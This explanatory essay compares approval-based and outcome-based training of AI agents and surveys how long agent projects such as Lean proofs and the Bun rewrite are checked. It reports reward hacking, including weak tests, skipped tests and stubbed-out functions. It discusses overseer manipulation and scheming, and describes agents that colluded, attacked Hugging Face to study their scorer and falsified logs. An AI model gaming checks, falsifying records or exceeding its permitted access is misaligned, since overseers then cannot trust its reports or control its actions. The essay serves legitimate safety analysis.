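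Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments. He agreed that approval is a significant handicap if people can specify the right reward. For the AlphaGo problem, he suggested making the overseer more capable than the agent, for example by having several AI systems help a person judge or having two AIs debate before a human judge. Even if the combined overseer is too slow to do the work itself, it can train a fast agent to do it. That agent can exceed human ability, but not the overseer's.

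### Whether approval changes what training rewards

Ngo also doubted that approval makes training safer. He pointed out that any set of approval scores can be turned into rewards that favor the same behavior over a long horizon. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in state s, the equivalent reward is

R = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. This subtracts the best approval still to come, so that an agent adding up its rewards does not count the same value twice.

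The database job illustrates the effect of the conversion when γ is 1 and the overseer does not foresee that the assistant will rig its checker, but approves of the passing tests in the afternoon.

| Action | Approval when the assistant acts | Best approval afterward | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the quick fix | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B, with an honest checker whose value the overseer foresees | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
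| B, with a rigged checker | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |

In the first two rows, the equivalent reward is the original immediate reward. In the last row, it is a penalty that exactly cancels the gain the overseer did not foresee, so B's total stays at 0.5, below A's 0.8. The overseer is still protected after the conversion because the scores are based on forecasts, so Ngo is right that the protection doesn't come from the length of the horizon. Shah asked why anyone would do the conversion, since the agent would then have to redo credit assignment that the overseer had already done. Ngo answered that a long horizon lets the overseer correct earlier forecasts after seeing the results. But that correction would also reward rigging the checker.

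Ngo's strongest safety argument is that overseers who forecast well can reward plans to manipulate them. For example, an agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time, planning to fill it with propaganda in favor of AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, is swayed by the propaganda in that prediction, and gives the opening a higher score. Training then reinforces the agent's plan.

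Ngo argued that if the overseer's predictions are too vague to reproduce the propaganda, they are also too vague to train an agent on plans that need as much detail. An overseer who can't foresee which bolts a rocket will need can't reward the agent for making them months ahead. This argument probably overstates how much detail good supervision requires. An engineer can approve a bolt because it meets a specification without picturing the finished rocket, and an editor can see that a plot is promising without imagining every sentence. Ngo thought predictions detailed enough for rockets but not for manipulation were unlikely, but he did not rule them out.

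He was also unworried about agents tampering with the training program itself, because he thought basic precautions would make that too hard to discover by accident. The OpenAI model that learned to make its testing software skip tests is a milder case, but it suggests that agents can fairly easily find weaknesses in the systems used to determine a reward.

Shah mainly argued that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behavior, while small errors in approval probably won't. His example was an AI that learned to drive a racing boat in circles, collecting points instead of finishing the course. A person approving individual actions would not have approved of the circling. Another commenter added that approval would produce a dangerous plan only if many separate judgments went wrong together. Ngo replied that the judgments are not really separate, because the overseer judges every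 action by whether it seems to lead to the same result.

Shah thought his main disagreement with Ngo was about whether people can approve an action without estimating its consequences. He thought they often can. For example, most people reject killing one patient to save five with the organs, and he doubted that they first predict and rate the outcomes. But he accepted that an overseer training an agent more intelligent than itself would probably have to focus on consequences. Their disagreement about incentives therefore depends largely on whether developers can afford overseers more capable than their agents. Shah's view is plausible if they can, but otherwise they will have to rely on outcomes, which makes Ngo's objections much stronger.

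Part of the dispute was about definitions. Shah suggested that an overseer could watch a whole attempt before approving each action. Ngo answered that an agent could then manipulate the overseer over many steps. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments support both, since MONA prevented the hacks only when the overseer used foresight to approve actions.

### Engineers and chief executives

If overseers can't judge long-term strategy, developers could restrict AI to work that people can judge soon after it is done. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argued that this would give up little. They doubted that a company run entirely by AI would have a large advantage over one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers.

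They call a goal short-term if people can evaluate the product on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has been carried out. Their main reason for doubting the AI executive is that the world is harder to predict further into the future. Elaborate weather models forecast the next few days much better than simple ones, but their advantage shrinks and eventually disappears at longer ranges. If business and politics work the same way, superior intelligence should help an engineer more than a chief executive. They also cite Swedish army test scores, on which doctors average 7.4 and the chief executives of large companies 6.7.

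Christiano agreed in a reply that AI would probably be relatively better at short, well-defined work, but he considered the test scores nearly worthless as evidence because executives also rely on experience and on abilities the test doesn't measure. Companies also pay executives as if their ability matters a lot. Another reader objected that unpredictability doesn't stop advantages from accumulating. A company that gains resources and technology each year can pull ahead even if nobody can forecast the details. The objection seems serious, because a chief executive's job is more to gain a larger share of the economy than to predict it.

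A third reader asked whether Amazon would do better if Jeff Bezos had time to read 100 times as much about the company. If so, an AI executive would have an advantage. If AI advisers did the reading for a human executive instead, the company would in effect have built a long-term planner from short-term parts.

Barak and Edelman's essay also addressed loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems with long-term goals overpower humanity. They argued that such systems would face people aided by short-term AI. Edelman, commenting as benedelman, asked why an AI without superhuman long-term planning would be more likely to take over than ambitious people with the same short-term AI. Christiano worried that people would depend on AI systems to contain other AI systems, and that the defending systems might have the same faults as the attacking ones.

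AI agents have since made rapid progress on longer tasks. *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, by a main author of METR's time-horizon study, reports that the time horizon rose roughly sixfold in the nine months after the study appeared, doubling about every three and a half months. But a 12-hour software task is still short-term by Barak and Edelman's definition, because people can evaluate the finished program. Kwa warns that the time horizon does not measure how long an AI can work alone. The progress therefore supports the prediction of powerful AI engineers but provides little evidence about AI executives.

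Barak and Edelman expected powerful systems to come from training on short-term objectives, because they thought useful outcome rewards would become exponentially rarer as tasks lengthened. Pre-training does use a short-term objective. But developers have also trained agents successfully on the results of whole attempts, helped by base models that already succeed fairly often, and this counts against part of Barak and Edelman's account.

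One of Barak and Edelman's examples is an AI programmer that writes its own tests and might write a bad one now so that its later programs pass. They considered this worry unfounded because training rewards each task separately. But in Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment, the model wrote the tests and the program in the same attempt, and ordinary training taught it to write weak tests. As single attempts grow to a day or more, models will have more opportunities to do this.

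### How short episodes become long ones

Christiano also described how developers could drift toward long horizons without meaning to. A company might first judge its AI's code without running it, then start to reward the results of running the code and watching users for an hour, because these give better information. Some of the AI's programs score well by hiding errors or faking user reports. Weeks later, the company finds these cases, labels them as bad and trains on them. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that the company would eventually catch, which requires attention to a much longer period. Christiano guessed that there was a 40% chance of tampering becoming a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

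Edelman thought that companies would notice a dishonest AI and respond, since it hurts its employer much as a dishonest accountant does. Christiano replied that the quickest response to a visible problem is usually to train it away, which lengthens the training horizon.

A comment under a 2022 post by Ajeya Cotra about AI takeover describes a more deliberate version. A developer can keep episodes short, say an hour, reward the AI immediately based on a best guess, and keep revising the reward as more information arrives. This does not slow training, and the AI learns to plan further ahead. Suppose the database job first receives a reward of 0.8, against an average of 0.5 for similar attempts. Six months later, the customer discovers damaged records, and the developer lowers the reward to 0.2. The attempt's advantage over the average changes from +0.3 to −0.3, so training now discourages the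 actions it had encouraged.

*Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's study of whether AIs might fake good behavior during training to gain power, distinguishes two kinds of episode. The "intuitive episode" is whatever unit the developer calls an episode, and the "incentivized episode" is the period after an action during which its consequences can affect the training updates. If a developer edits the rewards for hour-long attempts six months later, the intuitive episode lasts an hour and the incentivized episode six months. A system's optimization horizon therefore depends on when the developer last changed the rewards, as well as on how long the attempts were.

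The training algorithm also affects whether an agent learns a short horizon. Carlsmith discusses an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and cooperating, which gives 10 points to the next day's agent. Each day is a separate episode, so a short-sighted learner should always take the 1 point. Simple policy gradient agents did, but some agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, cooperated almost 90% of the time. The algorithm ignored rewards from later episodes, but agents that often cooperated also often began the day with 10 points from the day before, so their estimates associated cooperation with high rewards. A discount factor of zero therefore doesn't guarantee a short horizon when one episode can affect the next, as might happen if an assistant works in the same files every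 day.

### What a trained system comes to want

The incentivized episode describes what training rewards, but a trained system may learn a different goal. Carlsmith points out that if training rewards an agent for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, the agent could learn the goal of getting coins in those ten minutes or of getting as many coins as possible forever. Both goals may earn the same reward, and then the reward alone doesn't determine which one the agent learns.

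The weakest part of Barak and Edelman's argument is the claim that a system trained on a short-term objective will by default maximize that objective, so a long-term goal won't reliably emerge unless it is related to the objective. Christiano described one such relation. A system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to score well in training, so that training won't change that goal. Its scores would then look the same as those of a system whose only goal is to score well. He called the idea speculative and gave about a 25% chance that it would become a serious problem, without a simple fix, soon enough to matter. Edelman agreed that it was plausible but thought it would have to happen very consistently to defeat his and Barak's argument. Christiano answered that even occasional cases could be dangerous if developers couldn't tell those systems from the others.

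Ngo and Shah disagreed about manipulation almost entirely over what the training rewards. Both accepted that an agent trained one step at a time may still think far ahead, since predicting whether an overseer will approve of a long plan may require thinking the plan through. MONA's theorem also concerns incentives in training and doesn't guarantee anything about the resulting model's goals.

Carlsmith considers two ways of training a system for long-term work. One is to use long episodes, such as month-long ones. This directly penalizes the system for ignoring consequences within the month, but not for ignoring later ones. He still thinks it makes longer-term goals somewhat more likely, because the system gets used to thinking about distant consequences, though he finds this intuition hard to justify fully.

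The other way is to use short episodes to produce a system that pursues long-term aims. A company that wants an AI to maximize next year's profit can't run thousands of year-long attempts, but it can reward actions that seem likely to raise that profit. The AI may learn to care about either the company's assessments or profit in the distant future, so foresight approval can produce a long-term goal even though every reward is immediate.

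Training on forecasts may also produce the wrong long-term goal. The overseer may foresee that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not that it will harm other people along the way. Training on results after three years could distinguish a system that avoids such harm from one that ignores it, while training on forecasts may not. The reward hacking experiments did not measure this disadvantage, because they tested the models' behavior, and a model with a harmful long-term goal might behave well in all of them.

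Developers may not need systems with long-term goals. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, and an AI whose only goal is the reward for its next suggestion. If the person can recognize good suggestions but not come up with them, the AI does best by suggesting steps that actually lead to the billion. If the person is a poor judge, the plan will probably look good but fail, which is much less dangerous than a plan for taking power.

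Carlsmith lists reasons to doubt that this would be enough. People may be unable to check the most important work. Developers may not be able to control whether a system's goals are short-term, and someone could easily turn a powerful short-term system into a long-term one. Companies might also find it more effective to train long-term planners directly. He thinks people can check much useful safety research fairly soon, but that companies may well train long-term systems anyway.

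### Evidence that could settle these questions

Ngo's argument about cost is the easiest to test. Developers could train two copies of a model on the same long tasks with the same budget, rewarding one for actions people approve of before the results are known and the other for the results themselves. Outsiders would then judge the work months later. If the copy trained on approval did about as well, even on tasks where it was more skilled than its overseers, Ngo's case would be much weaker. If it fell further behind as the tasks got longer, Shah's stronger overseers would have to make up the difference.

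Researchers could test the novel argument by planting manipulative plans among honest ones and giving overseers steadily better forecasting tools. On Ngo's view, overseers will become easier to manipulate as they get better at recognizing good plans. Shah is probably right if overseers can learn to judge the honest plans well without being fooled by the manipulative ones.

Testing Barak and Edelman's claim would require a competition lasting months or years between organizations led by people with AI advisers and organizations led by AI. If they are right, the AI leaders' advantage should shrink as decisions take longer to show results. Further gains on software tasks that people can check the same day would provide little evidence for or against the claim.

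Evidence about a system's goals is the hardest to get, because high scores are compatible with many goals. Researchers can repeat Krueger and colleagues' experiment with modern assistants to see whether they give up reward in one episode to gain it in a later one. They can also change what a model believes about how its overseers will score it, and see whether its behavior changes to match. But a model that adapts to the scoring may pursue high scores for their own sake or as a means to something else. Apollo Research's *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* identifies the second possibility, in which a model seeks high scores now to accomplish something later, as the strongest reason to expect that reward-seeking will make models harder to correct. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to see what the model does when it believes that high scores no longer help it reach any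 later goal.

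## Evidence from long-running agents on what can be checked

Overseers can't infer a system's goals from high scores, so on long tasks they have to rely on checking the work itself. Accounts of several very large projects that agents completed in 2026 describe which faults people or programs caught during the work and which appeared only later.

### How long agents work

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR calculates an agent's time horizon from a curve that predicts its chance of success on a task based on how long skilled professionals needed. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

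The warning reflects a shortage of hard tasks. The tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that even the enlarged set has relatively few tasks that the newest models can't do. METR can therefore tell that a model's time horizon exceeds about two working days, but not by how much.

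Even with a precise horizon, an overseer couldn't predict how a particular job would go. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Agents also did substantially worse when METR graded their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests.

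As Kwa warned, the horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent runs. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a 12-hour task may take an agent only a few hours. Accounts of individual projects are a source for actual running times. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how agents wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem, and Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes a second attempt by a larger team. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) covers a similar project on an even longer proof. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into another programming language.

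| Project | Agents | Running time | What people did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, first proof | Dozens | 11 days | A researcher gave direction |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | No steering, but the software sent 19 automatic reminders |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents |
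| Bun | About 64 at a time | 11 days | Sumner read outputs and changed the agents' instructions |

None of these accounts gives the number of times a person stepped in. Anthropic's announcement describes the first Fermat project as "largely autonomous", while Martin says it relied on a researcher's direction, and both descriptions could be fair. The companies also chose to publish these projects because they succeeded. The projects show that agents can do useful work for days with light supervision when the task suits them, but not how long a typical agent can go without help.

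### How large a step to check

An overseer of a long run has to decide how much work to check at once. A step that is too large can contain a complete hack, which MONA does not prevent. Smaller steps are easier to judge but require more reviews, and a reviewer who looks at one command at a time may miss what the commands do together.

Here is an invented example. An assistant does a 400-step job, a reviewer needs two minutes to check a step, and there is a fault in exactly three of the steps. Checking everything takes 800 minutes, or 13 hours and 20 minutes. Checking a random 5% takes 40 minutes, and the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty step is

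1 − (380/400)(379/399)(378/398) ≈ 14%

| Steps the reviewer checks | Time | Chance of seeing at least one faulty step | Chance of seeing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 13 h 20 min | 100% | 100% |
| 253 at random | 8 h 26 min | 95% | 25% |
| 20 at random | 40 min | 14% | 0.01% |
| One random block of 20 in a row, if the faults share a block | 40 min | 5% | 5% |

The last column matters when each step looks fine on its own and only the combination is wrong, as when an assistant writes a weak test and later relies on it to pass sloppy code. Reviewing scattered steps almost never reveals such a fault. Reviewing a block of consecutive steps is more likely to reveal it, but only if the weak test and the sloppy code are close together. Even a full review may miss the fault if the test comes at step 12 and the code at step 310, because the reviewer has to remember one while reading the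 other.

These figures also assume that the reviewer recognizes every faulty step. If the reviewer instead recognizes each one with 70% probability, independently of the others, the chance of catching the fault falls to about 10% for the random 5% sample and 97% for the full review.

Sampling is much better at catching repeated faults than rare ones. Checking a 5% sample of each of 20 jobs takes 800 minutes, the same as fully reviewing one job. If the assistant makes the same kind of three-step fault in every job, the sample has about a 95% chance of finding it at least once, and a developer could then correct the training. But if the fault occurs only once and deletes the customer's records, the sample will probably miss it.

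A sampled penalty also has to be large to discourage a fault during training. Suppose the fault raises the reward by 0.4, and a reviewer who catches it cancels that gain and imposes a penalty. With a 14% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed about 2.4 for the fault to lower the average reward. A penalty that large might eliminate the fault, or it might teach the assistant to make faulty steps look better to the reviewer.

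Checking each step of a long task is enough only if faults are visible in the steps where they occur and individually correct steps combine into a correct whole. Someone also has to check separately that the whole is what the user wanted.

### Formal proofs

Formal mathematics comes closest to meeting these conditions. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a proof is written as code, and a program called the kernel checks every logical step. Checked results can also be combined, so if Lean has checked B, C, and that A follows from them, then A is true regardless of who proved each part or in what order.

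According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long. The first team of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reviewing each of those theorems for two minutes would have taken a person about six months of full-time work.

The agents shared the work through a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and others could look for unproved parts that were ready to work on. Each statement had its own file, which Lean could check independently. This gave an agent feedback on its part without waiting for the whole proof, and an error in one part couldn't spread unnoticed to the others.

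Checking each step kept out errors but did not ensure that the project progressed. Martin reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The proof checker was already available during those attempts, and Prove2Me fixed the problem by organizing the work.

For the second run, Anthropic replaced Prove2Me with a shared database and gave the agents no direction beyond their initial instructions. The agents used a third as many output tokens as in the first run and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. But they started with a lot of help, including 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first proof. The run is therefore good evidence that agents can organize the work of proving a planned series of results,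 but weaker evidence that they can do the planning, since they received most of the plan.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has independently confirmed the first result, as he describes in Xena's *FLT* (2026). He had a five-year grant to formalize a proof of the same theorem. He compiled the code, which took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's whole mathematics library, even on a machine with 96 processor cores. He also ran comparator, a tool that checks a proof against a separate statement of the theorem, and the proof passed.

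The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's agents turned it into about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

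Axiom also found problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables or missing assumptions, but 34 were noteworthy deviations that Axiom had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that their proof avoids the problem by taking a different route. The classification itself still holds, but expert review had not kept these faults out of print, so careful human review is a much weaker guarantee than a mechanical check of each step.

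People still have to check that Lean has proved the right statement. If someone mistyped the condition in Fermat's theorem as "n greater than 2 and less than 2", no number would satisfy it, and Lean would accept a trivial proof. Stating a theorem in Lean is also separate from proving it. Seven years before Axiom's proof, *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) stated the classification of finite simple groups in Lean but left out the proof, by adding an axiom that lets the user assert any proposition. A reader therefore has to check both the statement and the axioms its proof relies on.

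Checking that the formal statement matches the intended theorem takes a few minutes for Fermat's theorem. It is harder for the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on many definitions, including those of the 26 groups that fit no general pattern. If one definition were wrong, the kernel could still verify every step, but the proof would be of a different theorem. The definitions are a tiny part of the 43 million lines, so experts can concentrate on them.

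A proof of the right theorem may still not meet every aim of a project. Buzzard had also promised to add fundamental objects from modern number theory to Lean's library and to produce a document that people could use to explore the modern proof. The agents' proof does neither, and it follows an approach from the 1990s. Buzzard considers it mathematically uninformative, because number theorists were already sure the theorem was true, but exciting as a demonstration of what machines can now check.

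The proof checker doesn't check how the agents behave, either. An agent could produce a valid lemma after breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was meant to work in. In the second Fermat run, Anthropic therefore gave the agents no internet access, had a classifier check every command and file edit before it ran, and had a separate monitor review the team's actions afterward.

### Software with a strong test suite

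Ordinary software has no equivalent of the Lean kernel, but some projects have tests that cover most of what the program should do. Bun was a favorable case. Its old version was 535,496 lines of Zig code, but its tests were written in TypeScript, so they could also run on the new Rust version. They made more than a million checks on each operating system.

Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the new code, two others looked for reasons it wouldn't work, and a fourth applied the corrections. Sumner kept writers and reviewers separate, expecting an agent to favor its own code.

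By the end of this stage, every line had gone through two reviewers, but none of the code worked. No one could tell from a single file whether it would fit with the others. After the agents removed circular dependencies between parts of the program, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents fixed these one package at a time, then got individual commands to run, then worked through the failing tests. The step-by-step reviews may have prevented many errors, but they didn't establish that the whole program would work.

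One early failure came from the choice of intermediate goal. When Sumner asked the agents to get all the packages to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones, so the packages compiled but did less than before. Agents also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behavior stopped within a few hours. Rewarding agents for each package that compiled would have encouraged it. The empty functions were easy to spot in the code.

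The full tests then provided a check that the agents couldn't pass by writing empty functions. In the two days after the first complete test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version on May 14, after all the tests had passed on every platform, and confirmed by hand that they were running. No tests had been removed or skipped to make them pass. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do it.

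Anthropic later reported in a guide to such projects that 19 regressions, or things that used to work and no longer did, surfaced after the merge. More than a million checks had missed them. Anthropic fixed them and shipped the Rust version in its coding tool, Claude Code, in June. Sumner's team also ran 11 rounds of security review with Claude. It began feeding Bun's parsers random input around the clock as well, which had led to about 15 proposed fixes by July.

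Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, made a sharper objection, asking why the tests hadn't caught the bugs in the old version if they were so complete, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026). It is a good question, because Sumner's main reason for the rewrite was repeated memory errors that had reached users despite the tests. The tests could show that the new program behaved like the old one in the cases they covered, but not that either program was free of faults. The Rust compiler rules out many memory errors by itself, though not in the roughly 4% of the new code that Sumner's team had marked as exempt from some of its checks.

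The public release also took much longer than the rewrite. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) found no new release by July 27, 11 weeks after the last one. Over 18 days, the number of open code changes proposed by the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists missed dates up to mid-August, when more than 5,000 proposed changes were open. Both are critical posts by individual developers, and neither shows that the translation was faulty. The team was also fixing thousands of older problems, and an open proposal can be an improvement that nobody has had time to read. But the backlog suggests that once agents can write changes this fast, deciding which ones to accept can take longer than writing them.

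Another migration at Anthropic had checks at several scales. Mike Krieger used hundreds of agents to turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. The work had to pass eight gates between phases and three rounds of review by agents looking for faults, and it ended with a check that the new program matched the old one. That last check was possible because the old program was there to compare with. For a new program, someone has to decide what it should do and write the tests.

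### Work with no such checker

For a summary, a business plan or a research report, there is often neither a kernel nor an original. Researchers have tried to make such work checkable by dividing it into pieces that a person can judge. An early example is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), in which Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize entire books. The model summarized short passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, until only one summary remained. People could judge a single step by reading only the text that went into it, rather than the whole book.

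The method produced sensible summaries, and for about 5% of books, people who had read the book rated the summary as highly as a typical human one. But many summaries read like a list of events rather than a coherent account. This is to be expected when the work is divided up. Someone who summarizes only the third chapter can't know that a minor remark in it will explain the ending, and if they leave it out, no later step can restore it. Every step could therefore summarize its own text fairly while the final summary missed the book's main point. Today's models can take in a whole book at once, so they no longer need this method, but people who review a long agent run by reading summaries of its steps face the same problem.

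AI can also help people review individual pieces. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of code. The model found more bugs than hired human reviewers did, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model found about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports. The study covered short pieces of code, with models much weaker than today's, and doesn't show that the same help would be enough for a job of several hundred steps.

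Adding reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of faults will both miss only 9% if their misses are independent, but 30% if they always miss the same ones. The agents that reviewed Bun used the same model as the agents that wrote it, so their separate instructions made them look for different things but couldn't give them different knowledge. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that developers may use one idea of progress both to reward an agent's steps in training and to evaluate the finished agent, in which case a flaw in that idea will raise both scores.

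Some faults arise only when agents interact. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into bad results for the whole group. The database job could go wrong in a similar way even if no agent behaved oddly. One part of the job might identify customers by email address and another by account number. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with either part, but together they could create duplicate customers. To catch this, someone would have to compare the finished database with the old one, for example by counting customers and checking that the total owed on all accounts is unchanged. The developer can keep this comparison out of the reward and use it only to decide whether to accept the work, much as OpenAI could use long-term satisfaction only to decide on launches.

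### When agents study how they are scored

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test worked together to defeat such a check, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had access to over a thousand transcripts.

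Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of an error in the setup. They looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions to check whether they had solved the task as intended. Many therefore looked for ways to alter the record. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified some entries, all on a small scale. This shows an important limit on step checks, because a reviewer who judges each step from a log can judge only what the log contains. The agent must therefore not be able to write to the log.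 If it can, checking more steps from the same log may not help.

The incident fits the worry that an agent scored only at the end of a long run has a reason to study the scorer and, over days of running, the time to do it. The impossible tasks made this worse, because an honest attempt at one could not score. An overseer judging each step could have credited an agent for reporting that its task couldn't be done. The overseer could also have marked contact with another supposedly isolated agent as a fault as soon as it happened, without knowing what it would lead to.

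It is much less clear what in training produced the behavior. The agents were being evaluated at the time, so their motives came from earlier training, their instructions, the situation or some mixture of these. Some agents also took risks to collect information for the others, even though this was likely to make them fail their own tasks. That is hard to explain if training only taught each agent to maximize its own score, but training on outcomes might still have produced a broader habit of trying to beat scorers.

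Wijk and colleagues did not set out to settle this. Their investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or compare these agents with similar ones trained on step judgments. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases of misbehavior by major developers' agents, such as faking results, escaping from a test environment or doing something the user didn't want. METR now wants investigations in which outside experts can run the models involved and analyze their training data. With that access, researchers could give the same impossible tasks to versions of a model from before and after outcome training, and see when the interest in the scorer appeared.
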